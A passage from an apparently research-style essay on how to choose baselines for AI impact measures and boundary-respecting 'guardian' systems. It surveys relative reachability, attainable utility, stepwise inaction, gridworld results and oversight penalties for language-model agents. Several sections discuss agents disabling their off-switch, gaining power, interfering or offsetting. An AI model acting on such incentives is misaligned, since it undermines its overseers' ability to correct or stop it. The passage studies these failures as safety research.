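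The verdict also depends on which alternatives are in the model. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car finds a stationary car in its path on a highway. Its rules give a driver 10 seconds to take over, but it will crash in 8, so it steers into the safety fence and injures its owner, Bob. Let Bob's utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car, with a default of 1. The manufacturer considers two options, hitting the fence and carrying on. On that model the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, because carrying on would have been worse. Bob adds a third option, alerting him at once, and is sure that he would have swerved safely. If he is right, the car strictly harmed him. Beckers and colleagues do not try to say who is right, but their definition is useful because it shows exactly where Bob and the manufacturer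 disagree.

Under this definition, it no longer matters whether the floodgate has a spring. Suppose the default for every household is a dry house. Holding the gate then harms the 10 households above, because opening it would have spared them, and opening it harms the 100 below for the same reason. Once again, an abstaining guardian has no permitted action. To give it one, the designers have to set different defaults for different people. They might say that anyone who builds on a flood plain must expect occasional floods, in which case opening the gate harms nobody. But they could say much the same about people who bought houses beside a reservoir, so setting the default utility now requires judging what each household is entitled to expect.

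Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for choosing defaults, and they grant that reasonable people can disagree about them. Richens and colleagues add that a default utility can be hard to make sense of. In their example, Bob has a dollar, Alice steals some money from him through his credit card, and Eve gives him the same amount out of pity. Bob ends up with his dollar, so if the default is a dollar, Alice's theft was not harmful. To count the full sum as harm, the default must be a dollar plus everything she stole, which is more than Bob ever had.

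### Using current practice as the default

Medicine already has a default, the standard of care, which is the treatment doctors currently give. A guardian could likewise start from current practice and change it only when the change would help at least as many people as it hurt. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) shows how this can go wrong, using an invented example about latent tuberculosis. The example ranks six outcomes from 1, death within a year, to 6, a complete cure without side effects.

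| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | Death (1), chance 1/6 | Still latent (4), chance 5/6 |
| Strong antibiotics | Extensively drug-resistant disease (2), chance 1/2 | Cure with side effects (5), chance 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics | Multiple drug-resistant disease (3), chance 5/6 | Cure without side effects (6), chance 1/6 |

Nobody can see how the same patient would do on two treatments, so a trial gives only a range for the share of patients who benefit. Between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, so doctors adopt them. Between 1/2 and 2/3 do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, so the doctors switch again. But between 2/3 and 5/6 do worse on weak antibiotics than on nothing. Each switch was acceptable compared with the treatment in use at the time, but the final treatment is unacceptable compared with no treatment,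 the baseline the doctors started with.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer to rank treatments by average utility. If the ranks 1 to 6 serve as utilities, each of the three treatments averages 3.5. Such a ranking can never go in a circle, and the choice of baseline cannot affect it, because a new baseline only subtracts the same number from every option. This is attractive for a hospital, but a boundary-only guardian that adopted it would need to know how good each outcome is for people, which the mandate was meant to make unnecessary. The guardian could also let one person's large gain outweigh another person's loss, which a side constraint forbids.

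### Limiting the total instead

A designer could also set a limit on the total number of violations in the world, whoever causes them, and have the guardian keep the number below it. A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* wanted something similar, a way to use boundaries to help protect people from anyone's violations, not only the AI's. Under this rule, the guardian should hold the floodgate, with or without a spring, because holding it leaves 10 flooded houses in the world and opening it leaves 100.

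The rule needs no baseline for attribution, but, like the minimising mandate, it no longer requires the guardian to hold back. The guardian must instead intervene wherever the total is too high. For example, if a landowner upstream is about to break his own dam and the flood would exceed the limit, the guardian must stop him, even if the only way is to flood a few houses somewhere else.

Richens and colleagues describe a small financial version of the problem. Alice has invested $80 and can expect to get back $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant may scale the investment up or down, make a clever trade that adds $10 whatever happens, or cancel the investment and return the $80. Suppose the assistant is risk-averse and scores each option by the expected return minus λ times the variance, where a larger λ means more risk aversion. If λ is 0.004, leaving the investment alone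 scores 100 − 0.004 × 10,000 = 60. The clever trade scores 70, the best change of scale 62.5, and cancelling 80. The assistant therefore cancels, although the clever trade would certainly have left Alice $10 richer than leaving the investment alone. The score penalizes the market's variance as if the assistant had caused it, and cancelling removes that variance entirely.

An assistant that penalises only the harm it does, measured against leaving the investment alone, never lowers Alice's expected return. But this depends on the default. If the default were to cancel the investment, leaving her money in the market would count as harmful whenever she got back less than $80, which would happen about 42% of the time.

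They also prove a general result about objectives that depend only on what happens, not on what would have happened otherwise. A limit on total violations is one such objective. As long as the person cares enough about results, following any such objective will, after some change in how actions lead to outcomes, mean choosing a more harmful action over a less harmful one that is at least as good for the person on average. But the theorem defines harm relative to a default action, so it should not worry anyone who thinks that no default deserves special weight.

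If designers tell the guardian to limit its own effects, they need a baseline to determine which effects are its own. If they tell it to limit the total number of boundary violations, it must act against other people whenever they threaten to raise that total. They could tell it to keep the total low without violating any boundaries itself, but they would again need a baseline to determine which violations are its own. They would also have to set a limit on the total, and choosing last year's number of violations would make a past state the target.

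### Is one default simply natural?

Many people will feel that requiring a point of comparison complicates a simple matter, because the guardian does nothing when it sends no commands.

The problem with this answer is that it makes the verdict depend on the wiring. Suppose two floodgates are identical, except that one stays where it is when no signal arrives and the other has a spring that opens it. If the guardian sends no signal, 10 houses flood at one gate and 100 at the other. It would be strange if the guardian's duties to the households changed when a mechanic replaced a part. Engineers also decide whether to fit the spring, and careful ones ask which failure would be less dangerous, so the machine's "natural" behaviour may simply reflect their earlier judgement about whom to flood.

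Another suggestion is to imagine that nobody had ever switched the AI on. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, by the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna (writing as Vika, 2020), compares this baseline with the do-nothing baseline. She stresses that a baseline describes "what happens by default", not what should happen. It is meant to filter out changes that the AI did not cause, without asking people to spell out their values for each environment. This is a good reason to want a baseline that contains no moral judgements. After ten years, though, it is hard to say what would have happened if nobody had deployed the guardian. The town might have hired a human gatekeeper, built a smaller gate or moved to higher ground, and each possibility gives different numbers. In the same discussion, Alex Turner, another researcher on impact measures, remarked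 that each baseline represents a different assumption.

The objection is right about many cases. For a robot still in its crate, sending no command, having no power, leaving things as they were yesterday and never having been built all have much the same result. The same is true of a stranger who walks past a river he has never seen before. Such cases have an obvious way of doing nothing, which is probably why people feel there always is one. But if a gatekeeper falls asleep on duty and the town floods, he has done nothing in one sense, yet nobody would praise him for not interfering. The different ways of doing nothing have increasingly different results as people come to rely on a system, and they would rely on a powerful guardian more than on almost anything else.

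The baselines do agree about some actions. If the guardian poisons a well, it wrongs the people who drink from it whether we compare the poisoning with silence, a loss of power or the day before. A designer could use only the verdicts on which all the reasonable baselines agree. That would rule out a great deal of wrongdoing, but it would rule out neither holding the floodgate nor opening it, because each wrongs nobody by at least one baseline.

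Agreeing on a default may be more promising than looking for a natural one. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a contract should fix the "safe default" for each action before the AI acts. The default is the action that serves the same purpose while committing the outside world to as little as possible, and the operator cannot change it after seeing what it costs. This stops an operator from waiting until the water rises and then choosing whichever default clears him of blame, but the parties still have to decide what to write in the contract. "As little as possible" is easy to apply when an agent can draft a payment instead of sending it, but at the floodgate each action floods somebody's house. The people above the gate and the people below it would have to negotiate, and the result would depend on what each side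 could already claim.

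## Baselines in impact measures

Designers of learning agents had to choose a baseline some years before Critch and davidad wrote about boundaries. They wanted, for example, a robot that could carry a box across a room without breaking a vase, and they did not want to list in advance everything it might break. Many of them used an impact measure, which penalizes an AI for how far it moves the world from a baseline. The AI's score is the reward for its task minus the weighted penalty.

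Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write this as

U = u − μR

Here u scores the AI's task, such as making paperclips, R is its impact, and μ is the weight. u has an upper limit but R has none, so the AI cannot make up for an enormous impact by making an enormous number of paperclips. Ideally, it would make a few more paperclips and leave the rest of the world alone.

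Their baseline is the world in which nobody ever successfully turned the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine that the switch-on signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. R compares the expected future if the signal gets through (X) with the expected future if it doesn't (¬X). They would also keep the AI in a sealed box so that people could not tell whether it was on. Otherwise people's reactions to the AI would count as its impact before it had done anything.

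Every action moves some atoms, so R must ignore most differences. One of their proposals describes the world by billions of assorted facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is a complete list of values for these facts, then

R = max over V of | P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X) |

An AI could hardly take over the world without making some of these facts predictably different. The formula uses probabilities because small actions can have large effects by accident. Suppose the AI gives a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast. Because of this, he votes for Alice instead of Bob, which decides a very close election. Nobody could have predicted that, so the breakfast should barely change the probabilities.

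An impact measure can give misleading results even when an AI's effects are predictable. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) recount a case in which an AI's work very slightly unbalances the Earth, and the AI can calculate that this will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact means the amount of mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth is trivial by comparison. Designers therefore have to decide which changes matter as well as choose a baseline.

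### Five baselines

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, apply the idea to agents that learn by trial and error in small simulated worlds. At each time step t, the agent takes an action a in a state s and receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁ ; s′ₜ₊₁)

where r is the task reward, s′ is the baseline state, d measures the deviation from it, and β is the weight. With a suitable β, an agent will walk around a vase because the detour costs little. An agent with the task of making an omelette will still break eggs, because without them it would lose the whole reward.

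There are five main candidates for the baseline:

| Baseline | What the agent's result is compared with |
|---|---|
| Starting state | The state s₀ in which the designers switched the agent on, however much time has passed |
| Inaction from the start | The state at time t if the agent had taken the null action at every step since s₀ |
| Stepwise inaction | The state at time t if the agent had acted as it did until the last step, and then taken the null action |
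| Future inaction | The states that would follow if the agent took the null action at every step from now on |
| Specified baseline policy | The state at time t if the agent had followed, since s₀, a policy π′ that the designers wrote down |

The null action here has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is close to inaction from the start, but the two can differ because people may react to the presence of an idle machine.

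*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline and describes what each choice of baseline assumes about the world. The starting state makes sense if people have already arranged things to suit their real goals. Inaction from the start makes sense if processes already under way will do so. Stepwise inaction allows for people and other processes that keep adjusting to what the agent does.

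Future inaction extends the stepwise comparison to account for delayed effects. The agent predicts what would happen if it acted now and then did nothing, and compares this with what would happen if it did nothing from now on. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent could also choose a whole plan for the next τ steps and compare it with τ steps of inaction. That amounts to using inaction from the start as the baseline and resetting the starting point every τ steps.

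### Two ways to measure deviation

An obvious measure of deviation is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x ; y) = max over policies π of E[ γᵣ^N ]

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y. If the discount γᵣ is 1, reachability is just the best chance of ever arriving. If γᵣ is a little below 1, every extra step reduces it. The simplest penalty is 1 − R(s ; s′), which they call unreachability. Its weakness is that any irreversible action sends it to its maximum of 1. An agent that has broken one vase can then break a hundred at no further cost.

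Relative reachability avoids this by considering every state in the set S of possible states:

d_RR(s ; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max( R(s′ ; y) − R(s ; y), 0 )

The relative reachability penalty is the average loss of reachability across states, compared with the baseline. Breaking a hundred vases makes more states unreachable than breaking one, so the penalty is larger.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, R_N, which may be random and need not include anything people care about. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could expect under Rᵢ if it took action a in state s and afterwards did its best for that goal. With ∅ as the null action, the agent receives

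R(s, a) − λ · [ Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) | ] / [ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅) ]

Suppose a factory robot has two auxiliary goals, and after doing nothing it could earn 10 points on one and 6 on the other. Driving through a machine would reduce these to 2 and 6. Before weighting, the penalty is the total change of 8 divided by the do-nothing total of 16, or 0.5. Driving around the machine might change each figure by 0.1, for a penalty of 0.0125. The idea is that a broken machine interferes with many goals, probably including the correct one that the designers failed to write down.

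Relative reachability penalizes only losses, while attainable utility penalizes changes in either direction. Attainable utility therefore penalizes a robot even for becoming better able to do what people really want, which nobody minds. Turner and his co-authors included gains with shutdown in mind. If people are about to switch an agent off, disabling the switch increases what it can achieve on almost every goal, and a measure that counts only losses would not penalize this.

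### Interference and offsetting

The choice of baseline can give an agent bad incentives that it would not have without a penalty. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate one with a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats it when it arrives. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt.

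We can simplify this to three states of the dish: on the belt, beside the belt and eaten. All three are reachable from either of the first two, because someone can put the dish back. Once the customer has eaten it, only "eaten" is reachable. Suppose γᵣ is 1 and the baseline is the starting state, with the dish on the belt. If the agent leaves the dish alone, the customer eats it and two of the three states become unreachable, so the penalty is 2/3. If the agent takes the dish away, the penalty is 0. This is interference, the incentive to stop changes that move the world away from the baseline even when the AI did not cause them.

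A baseline of inaction from the start removes the incentive, because the customer eats the sushi in that baseline too. But this baseline creates a different problem when the agent's task is to change what would otherwise happen. In another example world, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets 50 points for taking it off.

Suppose the measure counts changes in either direction, and β is 3. Once the vase has broken in the baseline, an intact vase beside the belt counts as a deviation of 2/3, because two states are reachable that would not be in the baseline. The agent loses 2 points at every step as a result. If it saves the vase for good, it loses 32 points over the remaining 16 steps. If it puts the vase back on the belt and the vase breaks three steps later, it loses only 6. It keeps the 50 points either way. The agent therefore has an incentive,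 called offsetting, to undo the effects of its own action, including wanted ones, to bring the world back to the baseline.

An impact measure that counts only losses of reachability can still penalize an agent when a vase is intact but would be broken in the baseline. Suppose the discount factor γᵣ is 0.99 and the intact vase is three steps from breaking. The broken vase has a reachability of 1 in the baseline but only about 0.97 from the agent's current state, so the agent receives a small penalty at every step.

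Stepwise inaction removes both incentives in these cases. The customer would eat the sushi if the agent took the null action, so leaving the sushi alone incurs no penalty. The agent is penalized once, when it takes the vase off the belt. After that, the null action leaves the vase intact, so breaking it would only add a second penalty.

### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of three baselines and three deviation measures in gridworlds, which are small environments made of squares. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 20 runs. Agents received a hidden score of 1 for the behaviour the designers wanted and 0 for the bad behaviour the gridworld was built to expose.

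In the sushi world, agents with no penalty scored 0.8. Relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with the starting state as the baseline, and nearly 1 with either inaction baseline. Unreachability avoided interference even with the starting state as the baseline, but only because the agent could never return to that state, so the penalty was always at its maximum and had no influence. In the vase world, agents with no penalty scored 0.98. Discounted relative reachability and discounted unreachability both scored 0 with inaction from the start as the baseline, but every penalty worked with the stepwise baseline.

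A third world tested the choice of deviation measure rather than the choice of baseline. A box blocks the agent's way to the goal. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer path and push it aside. Relative reachability and attainable utility led agents to push the box aside. Unreachability failed with all three baselines because both pushes make the original state unreachable.

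The experimenters chose β separately for each penalty and each world by trying eight values and keeping the one with the best hidden score. This makes the failures more convincing, because none of the eight values prevented them, but the successes less convincing, because designers of a real system would not have a hidden score that already encoded the right answer.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli ran a similar comparison in five gridworlds. An agent earned 1 point for completing its task and lost 2, without seeing the loss, for a specific side effect:

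- in Options, pushing a crate into a corner;
- in Damage, bumping into a person who is pacing up and down;
- in Correction, disabling an off-switch;
- in Offset, rescuing a vase and putting it back on the belt;
- in Interference, stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

The agents had 30 random auxiliary goals. Most of the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of their world. The table shows which versions achieved the best outcome.

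| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction from the start | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility, inaction from the start | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
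| Attainable utility, stepwise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agent without a penalty passed the last two tests, so the penalties alone caused the failures there. Relative reachability probably failed because of its baseline and because it counts only losses. Turner and his co-authors expected it to pass all five tests if it used their choices for both. A version of their own agent that learned without a model of the world failed Correction, because comparing single steps misses most of a delayed effect.

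Five random auxiliary goals were enough to produce good behaviour in Options, which supports the guess that the ability to achieve one goal usually goes with the ability to achieve others. But the penalty weight, λ, had to stay within limits. Reaching the goal square ends the episode and leaves the agent unable to achieve any auxiliary goal, so the penalty fraction is exactly 1. The agent therefore gets 1 − λ for finishing, and if λ is greater than 1, it never finishes.

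### Larger and less predictable worlds

Gridworlds of this kind have a few dozen states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. According to the paper, relative reachability and attainable utility needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds.

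In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested a side-effect penalty in worlds with billions of possible states. The agent earned its reward by building grey patterns or removing red ones. The reward ignored green patterns, which the agent could easily destroy as it worked. The agent had one auxiliary goal instead of many, and a neural network produced that goal from what the agent saw while it wandered at random. For comparison, the researchers trained one agent with no penalty and another with a simple starting-state penalty for every cell that differed from its original value. On each task, most agents trained for about five million steps on sets of eight random worlds.

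| Task | Side effects with attainable utility, as a share of those with no penalty | Starting-state penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build, still world, few green cells | 28% | Few side effects, but less reward |
| Remove, still world | About 75% | Far fewer side effects, but less reward |
| Build, still world, more green cells | 63% | Fewer side effects, but less reward |
| Build, world with random growth | 39% | Usually no reward at all |

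In the world with random growth, some cells keep producing new yellow ones, so the world moves away from its starting state whatever the agent does. The agent with the starting-state penalty wandered erratically. The attainable-utility agent earned 11% more reward there than the agent with no penalty, but it earned less on the third task.

These numbers depend on a baseline too. The experimenters scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with how they would have looked if the agent had done nothing from the start. In a still world, that baseline is the same as the starting state, so the simple penalty almost directly measured what the test scored, which helps explain its good results on the still tasks. The fourth task is better evidence about baselines because it was the only one where the world changed by itself.

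### Rewarding future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues give the most explicit test of what a baseline does in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). They suggest that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place, such as put flowers in a vase, which is impossible if the vase is broken. They therefore gave the agent an extra reward for being able to carry out possible future tasks. Each task is to reach some state, and every state is equally likely to be the goal. A goal the agent could reach in n steps contributes γⁿ.

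This discourages breaking vases, but it also encourages taking food away from people, because an eaten meal cannot feature in a future task. To prevent that, they introduced a baseline policy π′, such as doing nothing, and an imaginary reference agent that follows it on the current task. When a future task begins, the agent gets its reward only after both have reached the goal. If the reference agent needs n′ steps, the contribution becomes

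γ^max(n, n′)

If a customer would have eaten the sushi under the baseline policy, the reference agent can never reach a state with the sushi intact, so n′ is infinite and the contribution is 0, even if the agent takes the dish. If the reference agent could put flowers in the vase in 10 steps, that task is worth at most about 0.90 with γ at 0.99, and the agent loses all of that value by breaking the vase.

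The paper also defines interference formally. There is an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward removed, some policy earns more of the extra reward than the baseline policy does. In a deterministic environment, the new reward provably creates no such incentive, because no future task can be worth more than γ^n′, and following the baseline policy already earns that.

The experiments used the sushi world, a world with a vase on the shortest path, the box world, and two puzzles in which the agent must collect coins without getting boxes stuck. The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per episode.

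| Extra reward | Interference: sushi | Side effects: vase | Side effects: box | Side effects: 2 coins | Side effects: 3 coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Approximate version, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
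| Approximate version, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory on the three-coin puzzle. The approximate version used a small neural network, which made it practical but less reliable. In both versions, adding the baseline removed all or nearly all of the interference without increasing side effects. This is clear evidence that the baseline does what its designers intended, but not evidence about which baseline to choose, since the paper assumes one has already been supplied and treats the choice as outside its scope.

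### What designers must still decide

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans reviewed this work soon afterwards in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. They conclude that designers still have to choose the baseline, the measure of deviation and the weight, and that each choice can go wrong independently of the others.

A baseline should describe a policy that does no harm, but doing nothing is a poor choice for a system in continuous control of, say, a car on a highway. Existing baselines also fail to distinguish between kinds of offsetting, which means undoing the effects of earlier actions. A robot that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again so that the wind does not knock over a vase inside. But a robot whose task is to save a vase should not undo the rescue. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the two cases differ causally, because the open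 door is a means to the task and the intact vase is a consequence of completing it. A better baseline would protect whatever the completed task causes and let the agent undo the rest. Lindner and colleagues can say how to do this when a task has a definite goal state and someone has a causal model of the world, but not when a task earns reward continuously.

One example of the problem with measuring deviation is an AI that runs a chemical plant and receives a penalty for the mass of waste it releases, compared with an idle plant. The AI may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Changing the penalty's weight does not help, because a high weight makes the AI shut the plant down and a lower one still makes it prefer the toxic reaction. The measure has to reflect which effects are bad, but impact measures were supposed to spare designers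 from having to specify that.

The usual way to set the weight is to start high, so that the agent does nothing, and reduce it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range may be very narrow. If only weights between 4.2 and 4.4 gave safe and useful behaviour, an engineer lowering the weight in steps of 1 would go from an idle agent at 5 to a dangerous one at 4. The problem is worse in chaotic worlds, where any movement eventually changes the weather. An AI that predicts such changes accurately will calculate a large impact for everything it does. Lindner and colleagues therefore recommend going back to Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison of probabilities, which, as far as they knew, nobody had turned into a working method.

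### Work in 2025 and 2026

All of these experiments, from 2018 to 2020, used small agents trained from scratch. Later work has mostly reused their baselines without settling the dispute about them. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses stepwise inaction for an agent that imagines the results of its actions before it acts, and its penalty covers only negative effects.

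Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, extend the attainable-utility penalty to agents built on language models. They replace the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be smaller models or simple rules, and each overseer gives a number to every action the agent proposes. The penalty for an action is the total difference between these numbers and the ones the overseers give to a cautious baseline action a₀, such as doing nothing or deferring to someone else. Nobody has to set the weight by hand. After each action it changes by

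λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

where ℓₜ is the harm just observed, from 0 to 1, α is the average level the designers will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 0.05 and η at 1, a fully harmful action raises the weight by 0.95, and each harmless one lowers it by 0.05. Overman and Bayati prove that average harm settles at or below α in the long run, and in tests on coding tasks and text-based games the observed rates came close to the targets.

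This answers much of Lindner and colleagues' worry about the weight, at least where harm is quickly visible and a few early mistakes are tolerable. But it makes the baseline more important, because a large enough weight always forces the agent back to a₀, so the proof holds only if a₀ is safe. Deferring is safe for an agent that proposes changes to a program, but doing nothing at the floodgate floods somebody's house.

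Other methods for language-model agents evaluate individual actions instead of the state of the world. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes several of them, including tests in which a language model imitates the tools so that the agent's mistakes have no consequences, guards that block actions that are hard to reverse, and labels that mark a tool as "read-only" or "destructive". Such a label implicitly compares using the tool with not using it, which is effectively a stepwise baseline. This seems adequate for deleting a file, but a label cannot show that not acting would do more damage.

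### A penalty for violations

A guardian's designers could keep this whole apparatus and change only what it measures. Krakovna and colleagues observe that relative reachability and attainable utility share a general form,

d(s ; s′) = Σₓ wₓ · f( Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s) )

where x runs over sources of value, Vₓ is the value of a state according to x, wₓ is a weight, and f either keeps only losses or takes the size of any change. For a guardian, x can run over people. Let vₓ(s) be how badly person x's boundary is violated in state s, and let Vₓ be −vₓ. If f keeps only losses and all the weights are 1, then

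d(s ; s′) = Σₓ max( vₓ(s) − vₓ(s′), 0 )

which is the violation that people suffer beyond what they suffer in the baseline.

The interference problem carries over to boundary-only mandates, but in a narrower form. A man who eats sushi violates nobody's boundary, so a guardian with a starting-state baseline has no reason to take his dinner away. It does have a reason to stop a mugging, because nobody was mugging the victim when the designers switched it on. This suits a mandate to minimise violations but not a mandate to abstain from them, since the guardian would be penalised for violations it did not cause. The baseline also accepts every violation that was already under way, so the guardian receives no penalty while a man who was already unjustly in prison stays there.

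Offsetting depends mainly on the choice of f. Suppose that, without the guardian, kidnappers would hold Ann captive, a violation of 3, and leave Ben alone. The table shows the deviation for four courses of action under three ways of counting, with inaction from the start as the baseline.

| What the guardian does | Ann | Ben | Any change | Increase in the total | Increase for each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
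| Nothing | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Frees Ann | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Frees Ann, then locks her up itself | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Frees Ann by breaking into Ben's house | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

If any change from the baseline counts, the guardian is penalized for Ann's freedom, as the agent was for the intact vase, and has a reason to give her back. Counting only increases in violations removes that reason. But if only an increase in the total counts, rescuing Ann lets the guardian commit up to 3 points of violations against other people without penalty, such as breaking into Ben's house. Counting increases for each person separately protects Ben, but the guardian can still lock Ann up without penalty, because she would have been worse off without the guardian. A stepwise inaction baseline would penalize this, because doing nothing once Ann is free leaves her free, so locking her up is a new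 violation.

A penalty differs from a side constraint because a large enough task reward can outweigh it. That flexibility lets an agent break eggs to make an omelette, but a guardian should not be able to break into houses whenever its task is valuable enough. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) suggests applying a limit on harm to others first, then using the objective only to choose among the actions that the limit allows. It also notes that attainable utility and the future-task method protect the agent's own options. People benefit only indirectly, when an action that would ruin the agent's options would also ruin theirs.

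Attainable utility penalizes changes in what an agent can achieve, which also discourages the agent from gaining power or disabling its off-switch. Penalizing boundary violations instead protects people more directly, but a guardian can gain power and disable its off-switch without violating anyone's boundary, so its penalty may be zero.

Of the baselines tested, stepwise inaction fits an abstaining mandate best. Like davidad's definition of piercing, to which it is close, it compares an action with what the AI would otherwise have done. It creates no incentive for interference or unwanted offsetting, but it also removes the incentive for wanted offsetting. If a guardian locks up an innocent man by mistake, it is penalized only once, because his imprisonment then becomes part of the baseline, as it did for the man walled in with concrete. If the baseline were inaction from the start, the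 guardian would be penalized until it let him out.

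## Baselines for a system that runs for years

Gridworld episodes are short, and nobody in them comes to depend on the agent. A guardian would run for years among people who watch it, react to it and plan their lives around it. Over that time, each baseline develops faults that gridworld experiments could hardly show.

### A car that is already moving

Suppose an AI is driving a car along a busy highway, and its designers want to penalise it for leaving other people worse off than if it had done nothing. Doing nothing could mean releasing the controls now, in which case the comparison is with a crash. It could also mean never having set out, in which case the comparison is with a road that has one car fewer, or with an empty road if we apply the same baseline to every driver at once.

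| Point of comparison | The AI drives on normally | The AI releases the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing the controls now | Saves people from a crash | Makes no difference |
| Never having set out | Slows other drivers slightly | Causes a crash |
| What other drivers expect | Makes no difference | Causes a crash |

With the baseline in the first row, a measure that counts any change penalizes the AI for every second of careful driving and not for crashing. If the measure counts only losses, it penalizes neither, and only the task reward keeps the car on the road. The baseline in the second row does penalize the crash, but not in every case. Lindner and colleagues point out that an AI may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving, in which case inaction from the start also leads to a crash.

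The third row gives the answers most people would. But expectations differ between people, and a single driver may be surprised by a swerve and also feel that he should have seen it coming. It isn't clear how to turn such expectations into code.

Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could write a safe baseline policy, such as slowing down and pulling over, but this takes time and isn't always feasible. Krakovna and colleagues don't think the baseline has to be safe, because the agent has not caused what happens by default. That is convincing for a robot that finds a vase already falling, but much less so on the highway, where the default is a crash only because the AI is driving.

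People may come to depend on a guardian that has protected them for ten years. Suppose one country gave up its army because the guardian defends it, and an enemy now attacks. Under stepwise inaction, the guardian can stand by without penalty. If the baseline is a world without the guardian, standing by may well count as harm, because the country would still have its army. But suppose a second country would have been conquered in the guardian's second year without its help. The same baseline lets the guardian abandon that country today. A baseline of what people expect from the guardian counts abandoning either country as harm, at least until the guardian announces that it will stop or becomes so unreliable that nobody expects much of it.

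### A door left open

Without a forecast, stepwise inaction does not count damage that arrives later. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, the baseline already includes the broken vase. Future inaction, the version with a forecast, penalizes the robot for dropping the vase.

Krakovna and colleagues show that the forecast still fails when the task requires the risky step. In their example, the shopping robot has to open the front door, and if the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase. Suppose reaching the shop earns 10 points, a broken vase subtracts 5, closing the door subtracts 0.1 for lost time, and the measure counts only losses.

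| Baseline | Leaves the door open | Closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction with a forecast | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 5 − 0.1 = 4.9 |
| Inaction from the start | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 0.1 = 9.9 |

With the stepwise baseline, the robot loses 5 points when it opens the door, because the forecast assumes that it will do nothing afterwards. Closing the door doesn't win the points back. Once the robot is outside, the vase would break if the robot did nothing, so walking away adds no further penalty. With inaction from the start, the comparison is with a robot that stayed at home, where the vase is whole, so closing the door saves 5 points.

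Part of the problem is that the forecast assumes the robot does nothing after each action. Lindner and colleagues say this lets a robot jump but not prepare to land. They suggest forecasting what the robot would actually do next. A robot certain to close the door would then avoid the penalty for opening it, but once outside, it would still have no reason to close the door.

The same thing can happen to the car. By accelerating, the AI sends it towards a red light and a pedestrian, and receives the penalty at that moment. From then on, the car will hit the pedestrian if the AI does nothing, so the AI gains nothing by braking. It may even receive a second penalty for braking if the measure counts every change.

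Suppose a guardian ends a war between two countries by destroying both countries' air defences, and it can foresee that a third country will attack one of them two years later. The foreseen attack counts against the guardian when it destroys the defences. After that, the attack is part of the baseline, so the guardian has no reason to replace the defences or protect the attacked country, even though that country needs protection only because of what the guardian did.

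### Delayed effects against offsetting

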